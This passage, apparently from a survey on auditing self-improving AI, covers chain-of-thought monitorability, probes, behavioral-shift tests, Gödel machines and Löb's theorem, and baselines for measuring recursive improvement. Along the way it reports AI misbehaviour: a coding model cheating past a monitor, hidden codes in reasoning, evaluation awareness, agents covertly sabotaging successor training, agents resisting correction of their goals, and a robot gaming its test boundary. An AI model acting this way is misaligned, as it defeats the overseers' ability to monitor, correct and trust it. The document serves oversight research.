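where $L$ is the output's length. Suppose the airline's agent writes two chains for the same request, and cancelling has a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The average is 0.5, so before the division by length, cancelling after the first chain earns $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$. If both chains say only "handle the request", cancelling is equally likely after either and the reward is zero.

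The model could get around the method by learning a code in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, the method also penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given chain of thought.

In the model with shortened reasoning, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On the mathematics questions it recovered only 23.6%. In the coding model, cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, so it remains a poor safeguard, but the results suggest that developers can partly reverse a loss of monitorability. Developers have not yet established whether the gains survive further training, so a system that keeps retraining itself might need the same repair repeatedly.

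### Probes and dictionaries from an earlier version

If the written reasoning is uninformative, an auditor with access to the model can study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from these numbers. Its score is

$$w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, and the auditor fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples. Retraining can change the activations, so a probe from the old version may fail on the new one.

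Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, a process called distillation. The other was the developer's chat model. The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 0.5.

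| Base model | AUC on base model | AUC on distilled model | AUC on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 |

The old probes worked about as well on the successors, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy. One likely reason is that a probe responds only to changes along its weight vector $w$, so rotation into other directions doesn't change its score. An auditor would learn more by testing the probe on the new model than by measuring how far the activations had moved.

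But the AUC measures only how well a probe ranks requests, and a working alarm also needs a cutoff. At the default cutoff, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. An airline that kept its old cutoff after retraining could get many more false alarms, even if the AUC had barely changed. Tsatsos, an independent researcher, tested only one distillation recipe and two families of base model.

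Sparse autoencoders give a broader view than probes. They describe a model's activations as combinations of features from a large dictionary, many of which people can interpret. Tsatsos summarises two studies that fitted dictionaries to base models and used them on the chat versions. Kissane and colleagues found that the old dictionary for Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, almost as much as the 99.01% preserved by a new one. For a small Gemma model, the old dictionary reconstructed the activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that old dictionaries reconstructed chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse, and that existing features activated in different patterns. A label such as "customer is angry" might therefore become misleading even if the feature still exists.

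A tool can also keep working while the model's behavior changes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been further trained to act as assistants. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. With negated statements such as "Paris is not in France", the probes detected truth almost perfectly in every model, while several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected their answers.

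Laubrock traced much of the change to the stage after the model has read the text, when it turns its representation of the text into an answer. A probe that examines only the text itself could miss such a change. For the same reason, a probe might show that the airline's retrained agent still recognises when a customer wants to cancel only one leg, even though it no longer acts on it.

### Comparing the outputs of two versions

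Auditors who can't see a model's internals can still compare how its versions behave. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a statistical test that works like a series of bets.

1. The old and new versions answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 for some behavior, such as rudeness.
2. A small neural network, trained on the scores so far, bets on how the two versions differ.
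3. The test multiplies the bettor's wealth, which starts at 1, by an amount that depends on whether the bet was right.
4. If the wealth reaches a set limit, the test reports a shift. Otherwise the network learns from the new scores and the test continues.

If $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of the old and new answers, the multiplier in the third step is

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

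where $\phi$ is the network and $\epsilon$ is how much change the auditor will tolerate. If the versions differ by no more than this, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If every prompt multiplied the wealth by 1.2, the test would report a shift after 17 prompts. The 5% limit holds whenever the auditor stops, so a large change can end the test early without raising the false-alarm rate.

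Richter and colleagues tried the test on models they had fine-tuned to remove safety training, and used a program to score toxic language. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of shifts even in the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, while false alarms stayed below 5%.

The test covers only the behavior the auditor chose to score. A test for rudeness wouldn't reveal that the airline's agent had started rebooking customers without asking. The test also compares the overall distribution of scores, so if the agent became ruder to people with complaints and more polite to everyone else, the two changes could cancel out.

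Random samples can also miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 5,000, a random sample of 2,000 prompts has about a 67% chance of containing no example of it. The new version may also recognise tests more often than the old one and behave differently when it does. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. These figures depend on the models writing down what they have noticed.

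### Evidence from systems that train their successors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary training, in which people chose the data and rewards. The studies of probes and dictionaries mostly compare a base model with a version its developers produced from it. A system that retrained itself every week could soon be many updates away from the version an auditor had fitted a tool to.

The RSI Control Arena experiments that Pu and colleagues describe are closer to self-improvement. They test whether an AI agent can covertly sabotage the training of a successor model. Some attacks succeeded without reducing performance on the assigned task. Monitors caught more sabotage when they could read the agent's reasoning, but they still missed some attacks. The experiments don't measure whether that reasoning becomes less informative over many generations.

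*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to track changes in Pythia and Gemma models over several generations of training on text that earlier versions produced. In Gemma, the autoencoder's reconstructions became less accurate, especially in deeper layers. Features in the early layers remained largely stable, while those in the middle layer became less useful for detecting particular properties in later generations. Further training of the autoencoder repaired much of this damage in Gemma, but Pythia showed a more lasting loss. These models did not choose their own improvements, so an improvement loop that selects for higher scores could change a model in other ways. An auditor who retrains an autoencoder for each generation would also have to check that its features still match their old labels.

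## Requiring proof before a change

Auditors would have much less to reconstruct if a system had to prove that each change was an improvement before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for such a system. A proof here is a list of statements, each either an axiom (an assumption the designer supplies) or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line.

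### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other is the proof searcher, which looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.

What counts as worthwhile depends on a utility function, typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

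$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ averages over the ways the environment might behave. At the airline, the reward might be 1 for each customer who gets what they asked for, with a penalty for each wrong cancellation.

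The designer has to supply six kinds of axiom:

| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory |
| Reward | Which inputs count as reward, and what computing and acting cost |
| Environment | How the outside world may respond to the machine's outputs |
| Uncertainty | Standard arithmetic and probability theory |
| Initial state | The starting program, including the proof searcher itself |
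| Utility | The overall goal $u$ |

The search then goes as follows.

1. The searcher runs a short program, called a proof technique, for a limited time.
2. The technique writes a candidate replacement program and builds a proof about it. It can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what a part of the machine's memory currently contains, so an invalid line can't get in.
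3. The technique can ask for a check of whether the last line of the proof is the target theorem.
4. If it is, and there is still time to act on it, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. Otherwise the search continues.

The target theorem compares two settings of a single bit that triggers the switch:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

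The left side is the utility of switching at time $t_1$. The right side is the utility of leaving the program alone, which includes everything the machine might gain by searching further and finding a better replacement later. Proving the theorem therefore shows that switching now has higher utility than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

The rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms, resources and current way of searching, and only if the axioms are consistent. A much better program may exist, but the machine will rightly accept a modest gain now if finding that program would take too long.

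The proof also has to cover later rewrites, because the value of switching depends on everything the new program will do, including any changes it makes to itself. The same rule protects the machine's goals, because it can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one.

### Why nobody has built a full Gödel machine

Some changes are easy to prove useful. If the airline's agent found a way to look up bookings twice as fast with identical results, the proof would need little more than the hardware axioms. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which the machine doubles the speed of part of its own proof searcher.

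It is much harder to prove that the line "confirm before any cancellation" helps. Its value depends on what customers do when the agent asks them a question, and on how a language model with billions of weights responds to one more sentence. Someone would first have to write axioms about both, and if those axioms were wrong, the machine could produce a valid proof of a false conclusion.

Even a machine with unlimited time must pass over some improvements, because Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, since people couldn't prove the value of such a change either. But people often adopt changes without proof. The airline accepted its confirmation line after 400 simulated conversations, while a Gödel machine might still be searching for a proof that the line was an improvement.

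The search can also be extremely slow. In one version of the design, a proof technique of $l$ instructions, drawn from a vocabulary of $K$, gets a share $K^{-l}$ of the search time. With 20 instructions and a vocabulary of 50, the search could take about $10^{34}$ times as long as running the right technique. The searcher is optimal only in the sense that this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the theorem. The machine could later speed up its own search, but only after finding a proof that doing so was worthwhile.

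Replacing proof with another automatic procedure doesn't remove the logical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026, preprint) calls a gate sound if it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. It proves that if the candidates can be arbitrary programs, no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

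Suppose the incumbent outputs 0 and a better program would output 1. A candidate can contain a copy of the gate and run it on itself. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program no better than the incumbent. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Making the gate random doesn't help, even if it only has to be right with probability two-thirds on every candidate.

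A Gödel machine with true axioms is sound but incomplete. The airline's gate is neither sound nor complete, because a sample of 400 conversations can make a bad change look good or a good change look bad. The theorem establishes only that every gate has some candidate that defeats it, not how often ordinary edits would do so, and a line in a prompt doesn't run the gate on itself. The result matters more if the improver can learn to predict what the gate will accept.

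### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described another difficulty, which would remain even if a system had excellent axioms and plenty of time. They considered agents that act only on proofs and can build other agents. The design is said to tile if each agent can approve a successor that works the same way. According to the reference page *Tiling Agents*, trust in a purely logical system would come from a proof that the later agents' conclusions are true.

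Suppose agent 1 takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal theory $T$, that the action is safe. It considers building agent 2, which will follow the same rule with the same theory. Agent 1 can't check all of agent 2's future actions in advance, especially if agent 2 is going to be smarter. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) called reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Agent 1 needs a general assurance that whenever $T$ proves an action safe, the action is safe. If $\Box X$ means "$T$ proves $X$", it needs $T$ to prove

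$$\Box X \to X$$

for every statement $X$ of the form "action $b$ is safe". Anyone who trusts $T$ already believes this. The trouble comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, given here in the form used by *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), where $\vdash$ means "proves":

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box X \to X), \text{ then } T \vdash X$$

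So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe" only when it can already prove that $b$ is safe. If $T$ could prove this statement for every action, it could prove every action safe, including cancelling all the airline's bookings. If it could also prove that cancelling them is unsafe, it would contradict itself. Agent 1 can therefore trust agent 2 only on actions that agent 1 could have proved safe itself.

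The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box X \to X$.

1. Construct a sentence $S$ that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $T$ proves $S$, then $X$", or $\Box S \to X$. Formal theories that include arithmetic allow this kind of self-reference.
2. If $T$ proves $S$, it also proves $\Box S \to X$, and it can prove the fact that it proves $S$. Combining these, it proves $X$. $T$ can carry out this argument about itself, so it proves $\Box S \to \Box X$.
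3. By the assumption, $T$ then also proves $\Box S \to X$.
4. This is equivalent to $S$, so $T$ proves $S$, and therefore also proves $\Box S$.
5. From steps 3 and 4, $T$ proves $X$.

The agent can't avoid the problem by refusing to change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent in this position cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

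The obstacle does not contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns the rewrites a machine proves worthwhile, but it could leave the machine with far fewer of them. A rewrite that only speeds up a subroutine may not require any general trust in the machine's own proofs. But open-ended self-improvement depends on replacements that will keep acting on new proofs, and these probably do require that trust.

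Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback. One is to let the successor use a weaker logic. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's finding that an agent can prove the consistency of its successor's theory only if that theory proves strictly less than its own. Successive agents could then justify fewer and fewer actions.

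Another option is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting it prove theorems but not act on them, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it can rewrite. This is probably closest to current practice, in which the improver suggests changes and a gate it can't edit approves or rejects them. The drawback is that the fixed part never improves.

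A third approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three rules, which let an agent combine the things it has proved, know what it has proved, and know that it knows. Many standard models of knowledge and belief include these rules and become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem and are still meant to describe a rational agent.

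Agents could also stop demanding certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile, but the paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such results would give an auditor an argument that the successor is probably trustworthy by the standards of the agent that built it.

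### When an agent has reason to change its goals

The Gödel machine has to judge a new utility function by its current one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show how important this rule is in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They assume the agent can make any such change at any time.

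One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. At time $t$, a hedonistic agent and a realistic agent would value this future differently:

$$\text{hedonistic: } E\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\Big] \qquad\quad \text{realistic: } E\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]$$

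The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. After the command, every step scores 1, so the sum reaches its maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$ whether or not the agent wins any more games. The realistic agent scores every step with its present function. It predicts that its future self would have no reason to play well after the command, so it does not use the command.

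Everitt and colleagues also describe an ignorant agent, which uses its current utility function but doesn't anticipate that a modification will affect its later actions.

| Agent | Utility function used | View of self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its new score |
| Ignorant | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
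| Realistic | Present | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is just as good by its original utility function, in all the situations its own choices lead to. The proof doesn't show that the utility function is a good one. If the developers specified it badly and tried to replace it, the agent would resist, because the replacement looks worse by the current function. The agent might also switch off its own learning or exploration. The proof doesn't rule out a chess-playing agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

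An improvement loop can have the hedonistic flaw even if no part of it has goals in any rich sense. If the airline's gate scored each candidate with the candidate's own scoring rule, a version that stopped counting reinstated bookings as errors would win. Scoring every candidate with the incumbent's rule removes that advantage, but it can block a correction to a bad rule.

### Small errors in choosing

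The result for realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allow for small mistakes, and much of the protection disappears. They consider an agent whose initial choice is worth at most $\epsilon$ less than the best one available. By step $t$, its expected future value may have fallen below that of the original policy by as much as

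$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of $\epsilon$ today may adopt a successor that does far more damage later. Suppose each step is worth at most 1 point, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so an agent can expect at most 10 points. The possible loss is 0.1 points at step 1, about 0.3 at step 11 and 2.4 at step 31, and by step 45 it reaches the full 10 points.

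Errors in what the agent knows don't build up like this. Tětek and colleagues examine agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent won't adopt a successor that does worse by its own mistaken standard, so the error doesn't grow. The loss can still be large. A utility function that is off by 0.1 at each step could lose the agent 2 of the 10 points in the example, from the first step onwards.

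These are worst cases for an agent that can change itself in any way and that nobody corrects, and few real agents would come close to them. Still, the result means that showing once that an agent is nearly optimal isn't enough to show that its successors will be. If an auditor established at step 20 that the agent's choices were again within $\epsilon$ of the best, the bound would restart from that step, which is a reason to repeat audits.

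### Growth that undermines learning

A change that provably raises a system's utility today can still leave it less able to learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that, like a Gödel machine, adopt a change when they can prove that it raises utility, but these agents need only prove an immediate gain.

The argument depends on capacity, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which a family of models can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Suppose the airline's agent decides whether to ask for confirmation. If it can only choose a ticket price above which it asks, its capacity is 1. If it can write a separate exception for each past customer, its capacity has no limit. It could then get every past case right by memorising them all, and its record would be no guide to how it will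 treat the next customer.

If a model has limited capacity and does well on enough examples, learning theory guarantees that it will probably do about as well on new examples from the same source, whatever that source is. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a single finite limit covers the capacity of every model family it can reach. They also show that an agent can lose the guarantee if its utility function rewards a good fit to current data plus even slightly more capacity, and if it can always add capacity. Such an agent can keep accepting changes that provably increase its utility until no number of examples is enough for the guarantee to hold.

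A system can lose the guarantee and still be able to learn. Large neural networks often do well on new cases even though bounds of this kind are far too loose to explain why.

The proposed remedy is a gate with two conditions. Let $\widehat{R}_V$ be a model's error rate on $n_v$ held-out validation examples. The gate accepts a new model only if

$$\widehat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \widehat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

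and only if the new model belongs to a family, chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most $K(m)$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. Each measured error rate may be off by $\varepsilon_V$, so a gap of $2\varepsilon_V$ could be due to chance alone. The additional margin $\tau$ is the real improvement that the rule guarantees, with a probability of at least $1-\delta_V$. The size of $\varepsilon_V$ is roughly

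$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K(m)+\log(1/\delta_V)}{n_v}}$$

up to a constant. Because this allowance covers the whole family at once, the gate can use the same validation examples for many changes, provided that nobody uses them to set the cap or the margins. In numerical experiments, the rule accepted a few early edits and then stopped, while agents without it kept adding complexity and did worse on new data.

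The rule would be very demanding for an agent built on a language model. Suppose the airline allows new prompt lines of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, with the model's weights fixed. There are $10{,}000^{20}$ possible lines, so the capacity is at most 266. The confirmation line reduced wrong cancellations from 12 to 3 in 400, or by 2.25 percentage points. An improvement of that size would pass only if $\varepsilon_V$ were about 1 point. If the constant is 1 and $\delta_V$ is 5%, that would take around 2.7 million test conversations.

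Retraining is worse. The paper suggests bounding the capacity of a common type of network with $W$ weights by a multiple of $W \log W$, which is about 160 billion for 7 billion weights. With any realistic validation set, $\varepsilon_V$ would then exceed 100%.

The guarantee also assumes independent examples from a fixed source. A self-modifying agent rarely has these, because its changes affect its own data. For an airline, the rule is more useful as a warning to watch both the measured gain and the growth in complexity than as a procedure to apply as written.

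### What proof would give an auditor

Checking a finished proof is quick and mechanical, even when finding it was hard. If every change came with a proof, reviewers could keep up with the number of changes, and each proof would have to account for the changes already in place. If the airline's agent had been required to prove that no ticket is ever cancelled without the customer's agreement, it could not have installed the rebooking tool that cancelled tickets without asking, because no such proof exists.

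The auditor would instead have to judge whether the axioms describe real customers, whether they are still true a year later, and whether the utility function captures what the airline wants. The auditor would also need a separate copy of the proof checker and a record of every proof, because a Gödel machine can rewrite its own checker and axioms.

Proof suits some parts of a harness. A programmer could plausibly prove that a short piece of code blocks the cancellation function until the customer has typed "yes", without knowing anything about the language model. But nobody can yet write down a useful set of axioms for the model itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observed in 2014 that the field's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic, and this is even more true of today's agents.

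Builders of self-improving systems therefore rely on tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Schmidhuber's own earlier practical systems also tested their changes, measuring whether reward came in faster after each self-modification and undoing those that had not sped it up.

Moser and colleagues prove that testing can restore a limited form of the missing guarantee. If the number of candidates is finite and known in advance, and the gate runs each one for a fixed time, it can find an improvement whenever one exists and never accept a false one. But "improvement" here means only a higher score on the time-limited test. The researchers construct a series of changes in which every step raises that score but lowers the system's true performance. A gate that compares each version only with the previous one would approve the whole series.

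## Choosing the baseline

An audit therefore needs more than a comparison with the previous version. Suppose the airline announces after a year that its agent "keeps getting better at improving itself". *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a preprint by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), distinguishes five claims that such a statement might contain, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | At the airline | Comparison that tests it |
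|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | December's agent serves customers better than January's | Both agents on the same held-out tasks |
| Gains accumulate | The agent improved through successive changes | Versions from several dates on the same held-out tasks |
| Gains recur | The loop would produce a better agent if the airline ran it again | Two or more full runs from January's agent |
| The improver is better | December's improver makes better changes than January's | Both improvers on copies of one starting agent, with equal budgets |
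| Improver gains grow | The improver's advantage keeps increasing | The previous comparison, repeated over time |

Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support another. A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three claims. An improver can also get better while the agent's scores stay the same, for instance because they are already close to the maximum.

### The original system and the incumbent

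The currently installed version is the natural baseline for deciding whether to install a change, but a poor one for tracking progress over a year. Suppose the airline's gate ignores any fall of up to half a percentage point in the share of satisfied customers. Twenty accepted changes could then lower that share by 10 points. Comparing the current agent with January's on the same tasks would reveal the decline.

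A long list of accepted changes doesn't show that a system has improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop that accepted a new skill only after the skill passed several tests, including one on a held-out task. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn. One test used a spherical boundary to check whether the robot had reached its target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

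Comparing a self-modifying system with its original version can exaggerate progress if the original was unusually bad. In the Hyperagents experiments, the starting agent scored 0 at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its answers. The best agents from five runs had a median accuracy of 0.710. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning the format. An existing human-designed AI reviewer scored 0.630, which is a more informative baseline than 0.

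Both versions also need the same resources for each task. If December's agent drafts five replies and sends the best one, January's agent might have done equally well with five drafts. The grader shouldn't share the errors of the judge that selected the changes.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a preprint by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), met most of these conditions. Its system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an agent that does research tasks such as training a model to reach a target. Every version of the agent had the same dollar budget for each task, which covered using the language model and running the agent's code. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's score on private test data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

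Selecting the best of many noisy scores can produce part of such a gain. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection, and it matched or beat the human-built one on all four. This is good evidence that the final system is better.

The evidence that gains accumulated is weaker. On the outside benchmarks, the version from step 47 and the final version from step 85 both beat the starting agent, but the final version did better than the step 47 version on only two of the four. The changes between those steps may have helped with some kinds of work at the expense of others.

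Chen, Zhu and Zheng report a clearer slowdown in the improvement of ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting electrocardiograms. Its error rate on the data that guided its changes fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, however, the gains in each round were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and performance on three of the benchmarks fell in the last round. A single test at the end would have shown a large total gain but not that improvement had nearly stopped.

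### Running the whole loop again

Chance affects which edits a language model proposes, and an early edit can determine what later versions build on. Testing the finished agent ten times measures how much its score varies, but doesn't show whether another run of the loop would have produced an equally good agent. To find out, an auditor would have to restart the loop from January's agent and test the resulting agent.

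Srikanth and colleagues ran their full procedure twice more. Both produced improvements, but one accepted two rewrites and the other four, compared with seven in the main run. Someone who had read only about the main run would have expected too much from the next one.

Two successful runs are limited evidence, because a loop that works only half the time would succeed twice in a row in a quarter of cases. Developers should report how much results vary between runs, and say whether they are claiming an average gain or a high chance of some gain.

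### Spending the same budget differently

Trying 99 rewrites takes a lot of computing. The airline could instead use that computing to let its original agent write many replies and select the best, or to run a larger search for good prompts with its original improver. If either did as well, the airline would have no reason to credit self-modification with the gain.

The choice of budget can change a result considerably. In the preprint *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) added a component to Hyperagents that predicts how a proposed edit will affect each task, so that the improver can revise a weak proposal before testing it. They measured the best score found so far, averaged over 40 rounds. On coding tasks, the median was 0.306 with the component and 0.210 without it, or 46% higher.

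However, predictions and revisions use extra tokens in every round. When Xie and colleagues gave both systems the same total number of tokens, the advantage was 10.9%. The component still seems useful, but most of its advantage per round disappeared once token use was equal. Both systems modify themselves, so the experiment doesn't compare self-modification with ordinary search. That comparison would also need to give both systems the same number of tokens.

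A developer also has to say what the comparison holds equal, because two loops can make the same number of proposals while using very different amounts of computing or time. To decide whether a loop was worth running, the airline would have to count all the resources it used, including those that went into failed candidates and the hours its staff spent on repairs.

### A run with a frozen improver

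To test whether letting the improver change helps, developers can run the loop twice, once normally and once with the improver fixed at its first version. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports this comparison on SWE-bench, where the self-editing agents scored 11 points higher, and attributes the advantage to improvements that build on one another.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, a single-author preprint, reanalyses the public logs and supports a narrower explanation, which is that self-editing agents were better at producing agents that still worked. Their success rate was 49% versus 33% on SWE-bench, and 75% versus 23% on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, it also rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second.

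There is much less evidence that the working edits were better. On average, a working edit raised the SWE-bench score by 1.1 points when agents edited themselves and lowered it by 0.7 points with the fixed editor, but individual edits varied so much that this difference is about the size of its standard error. Higher-scoring agents didn't make better edits either, and the average gain per edit fell over the generations.

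The edits also seem to have had little to do with the failures that prompted them. In most rounds, the program picked one of the parent's failed tasks at random and requested an improvement based on it. If seeing a particular failure helped, the new agent should have solved that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Of the 145 edits that allowed this comparison, 12 fixed the chosen task, and about 16 would have if the choice had made no difference. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more. A typical self-edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

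Selection could still have produced the rising scores. The reanalysis simulated runs in which the effects of helpful and harmful edits averaged zero. The simulated program favoured higher-scoring agents as parents, as the real one did.

| SWE-bench run | Highest score observed | Median highest score in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | 50% | 51% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% |
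| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 23% | 24% |

The simulations used measurements from the runs they reproduced, so they show only that selection alone could explain the results. The original program also tested each agent only once, so the effect of each edit is uncertain.

If the explanation is right, the improver did get better, but only in a limited way. Raising the share of working agents from 43% to 100% would multiply the number of candidates by about 2.3, after which no more progress of this kind would be possible. Such an improvement gives little reason to expect gains that keep growing.

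Even the higher success rate doesn't prove that later agents were better editors in general, because the two improvers had different tasks. The fixed editor worked on code that grew less and less like its own, while each self-editing agent worked on its own code.

### A better improver or an easier starting point

Comparing gains from different stages of one run has the same problem. Suppose January's improver raised the agent's score by 0.1 and December's raised it by 0.8. The agent had also changed in between, so it may have been easier to improve in December.

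Let $g(s, I)$ be the expected gain when improver $I$ works on system $s$ with a given budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use an example with two states of the system, A and B, both of which score zero. At the airline, the agent in state A might misunderstand most requests. In state B it might understand them perfectly but write its answers in a format that the scoring program can't read. Almost any improver could fix B quickly. The expected gains are:

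| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| January's improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 |
| December's improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (observed) |

The run gives only the two observed values, so December's improver appears better by 0.7, even though the improvers are equally good from either starting point. Matching the starting scores wouldn't expose the mistake, because both states score zero. An improver may also appear to be getting worse when it is getting better, because gains can shrink as the agent approaches the maximum score.

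More runs of the same kind may not help. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the system's state completely determines its improver, no number of runs can show whether the improver makes a difference, because the data could be exactly the same if it made none. Real loops involve some chance, so the same state can occasionally occur with different improvers. But a system that changes its improver only through its own accumulated edits is close to the case in the proof.

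### The swap test

The missing values can be measured directly. In a swap test, the airline would do the following.

1. Make two identical copies of one starting agent.
2. Let January's improver work on one copy and December's on the other, with the same budget, tools and underlying model.
3. Test the resulting agents on held-out tasks.
4. Repeat the procedure to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

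The quantity of interest is

$$g(s, I_{\text{December}}) - g(s, I_{\text{January}})$$

In the two-state example it is zero from either A or B. In other cases the answer may depend on the starting agent, so the airline should either name the agent it used or average over several.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes two forms of the test. Developers can give both improvers the same experience, which shows how well each one uses it, or let each collect its own within the same limits, which also tests how well it chooses what to try. Developers should report the gain from each improver as well as the difference, because an improver that lowers the score by 1 point beats one that lowers it by 3, but its changes still make the system worse and shouldn't be installed.

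Swap tests have given mixed results so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that in MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improver, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a released system, compared with 4.9 for the original. In STOP, a 2024 program that rewrites the code it uses to improve other code, the later improver was better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

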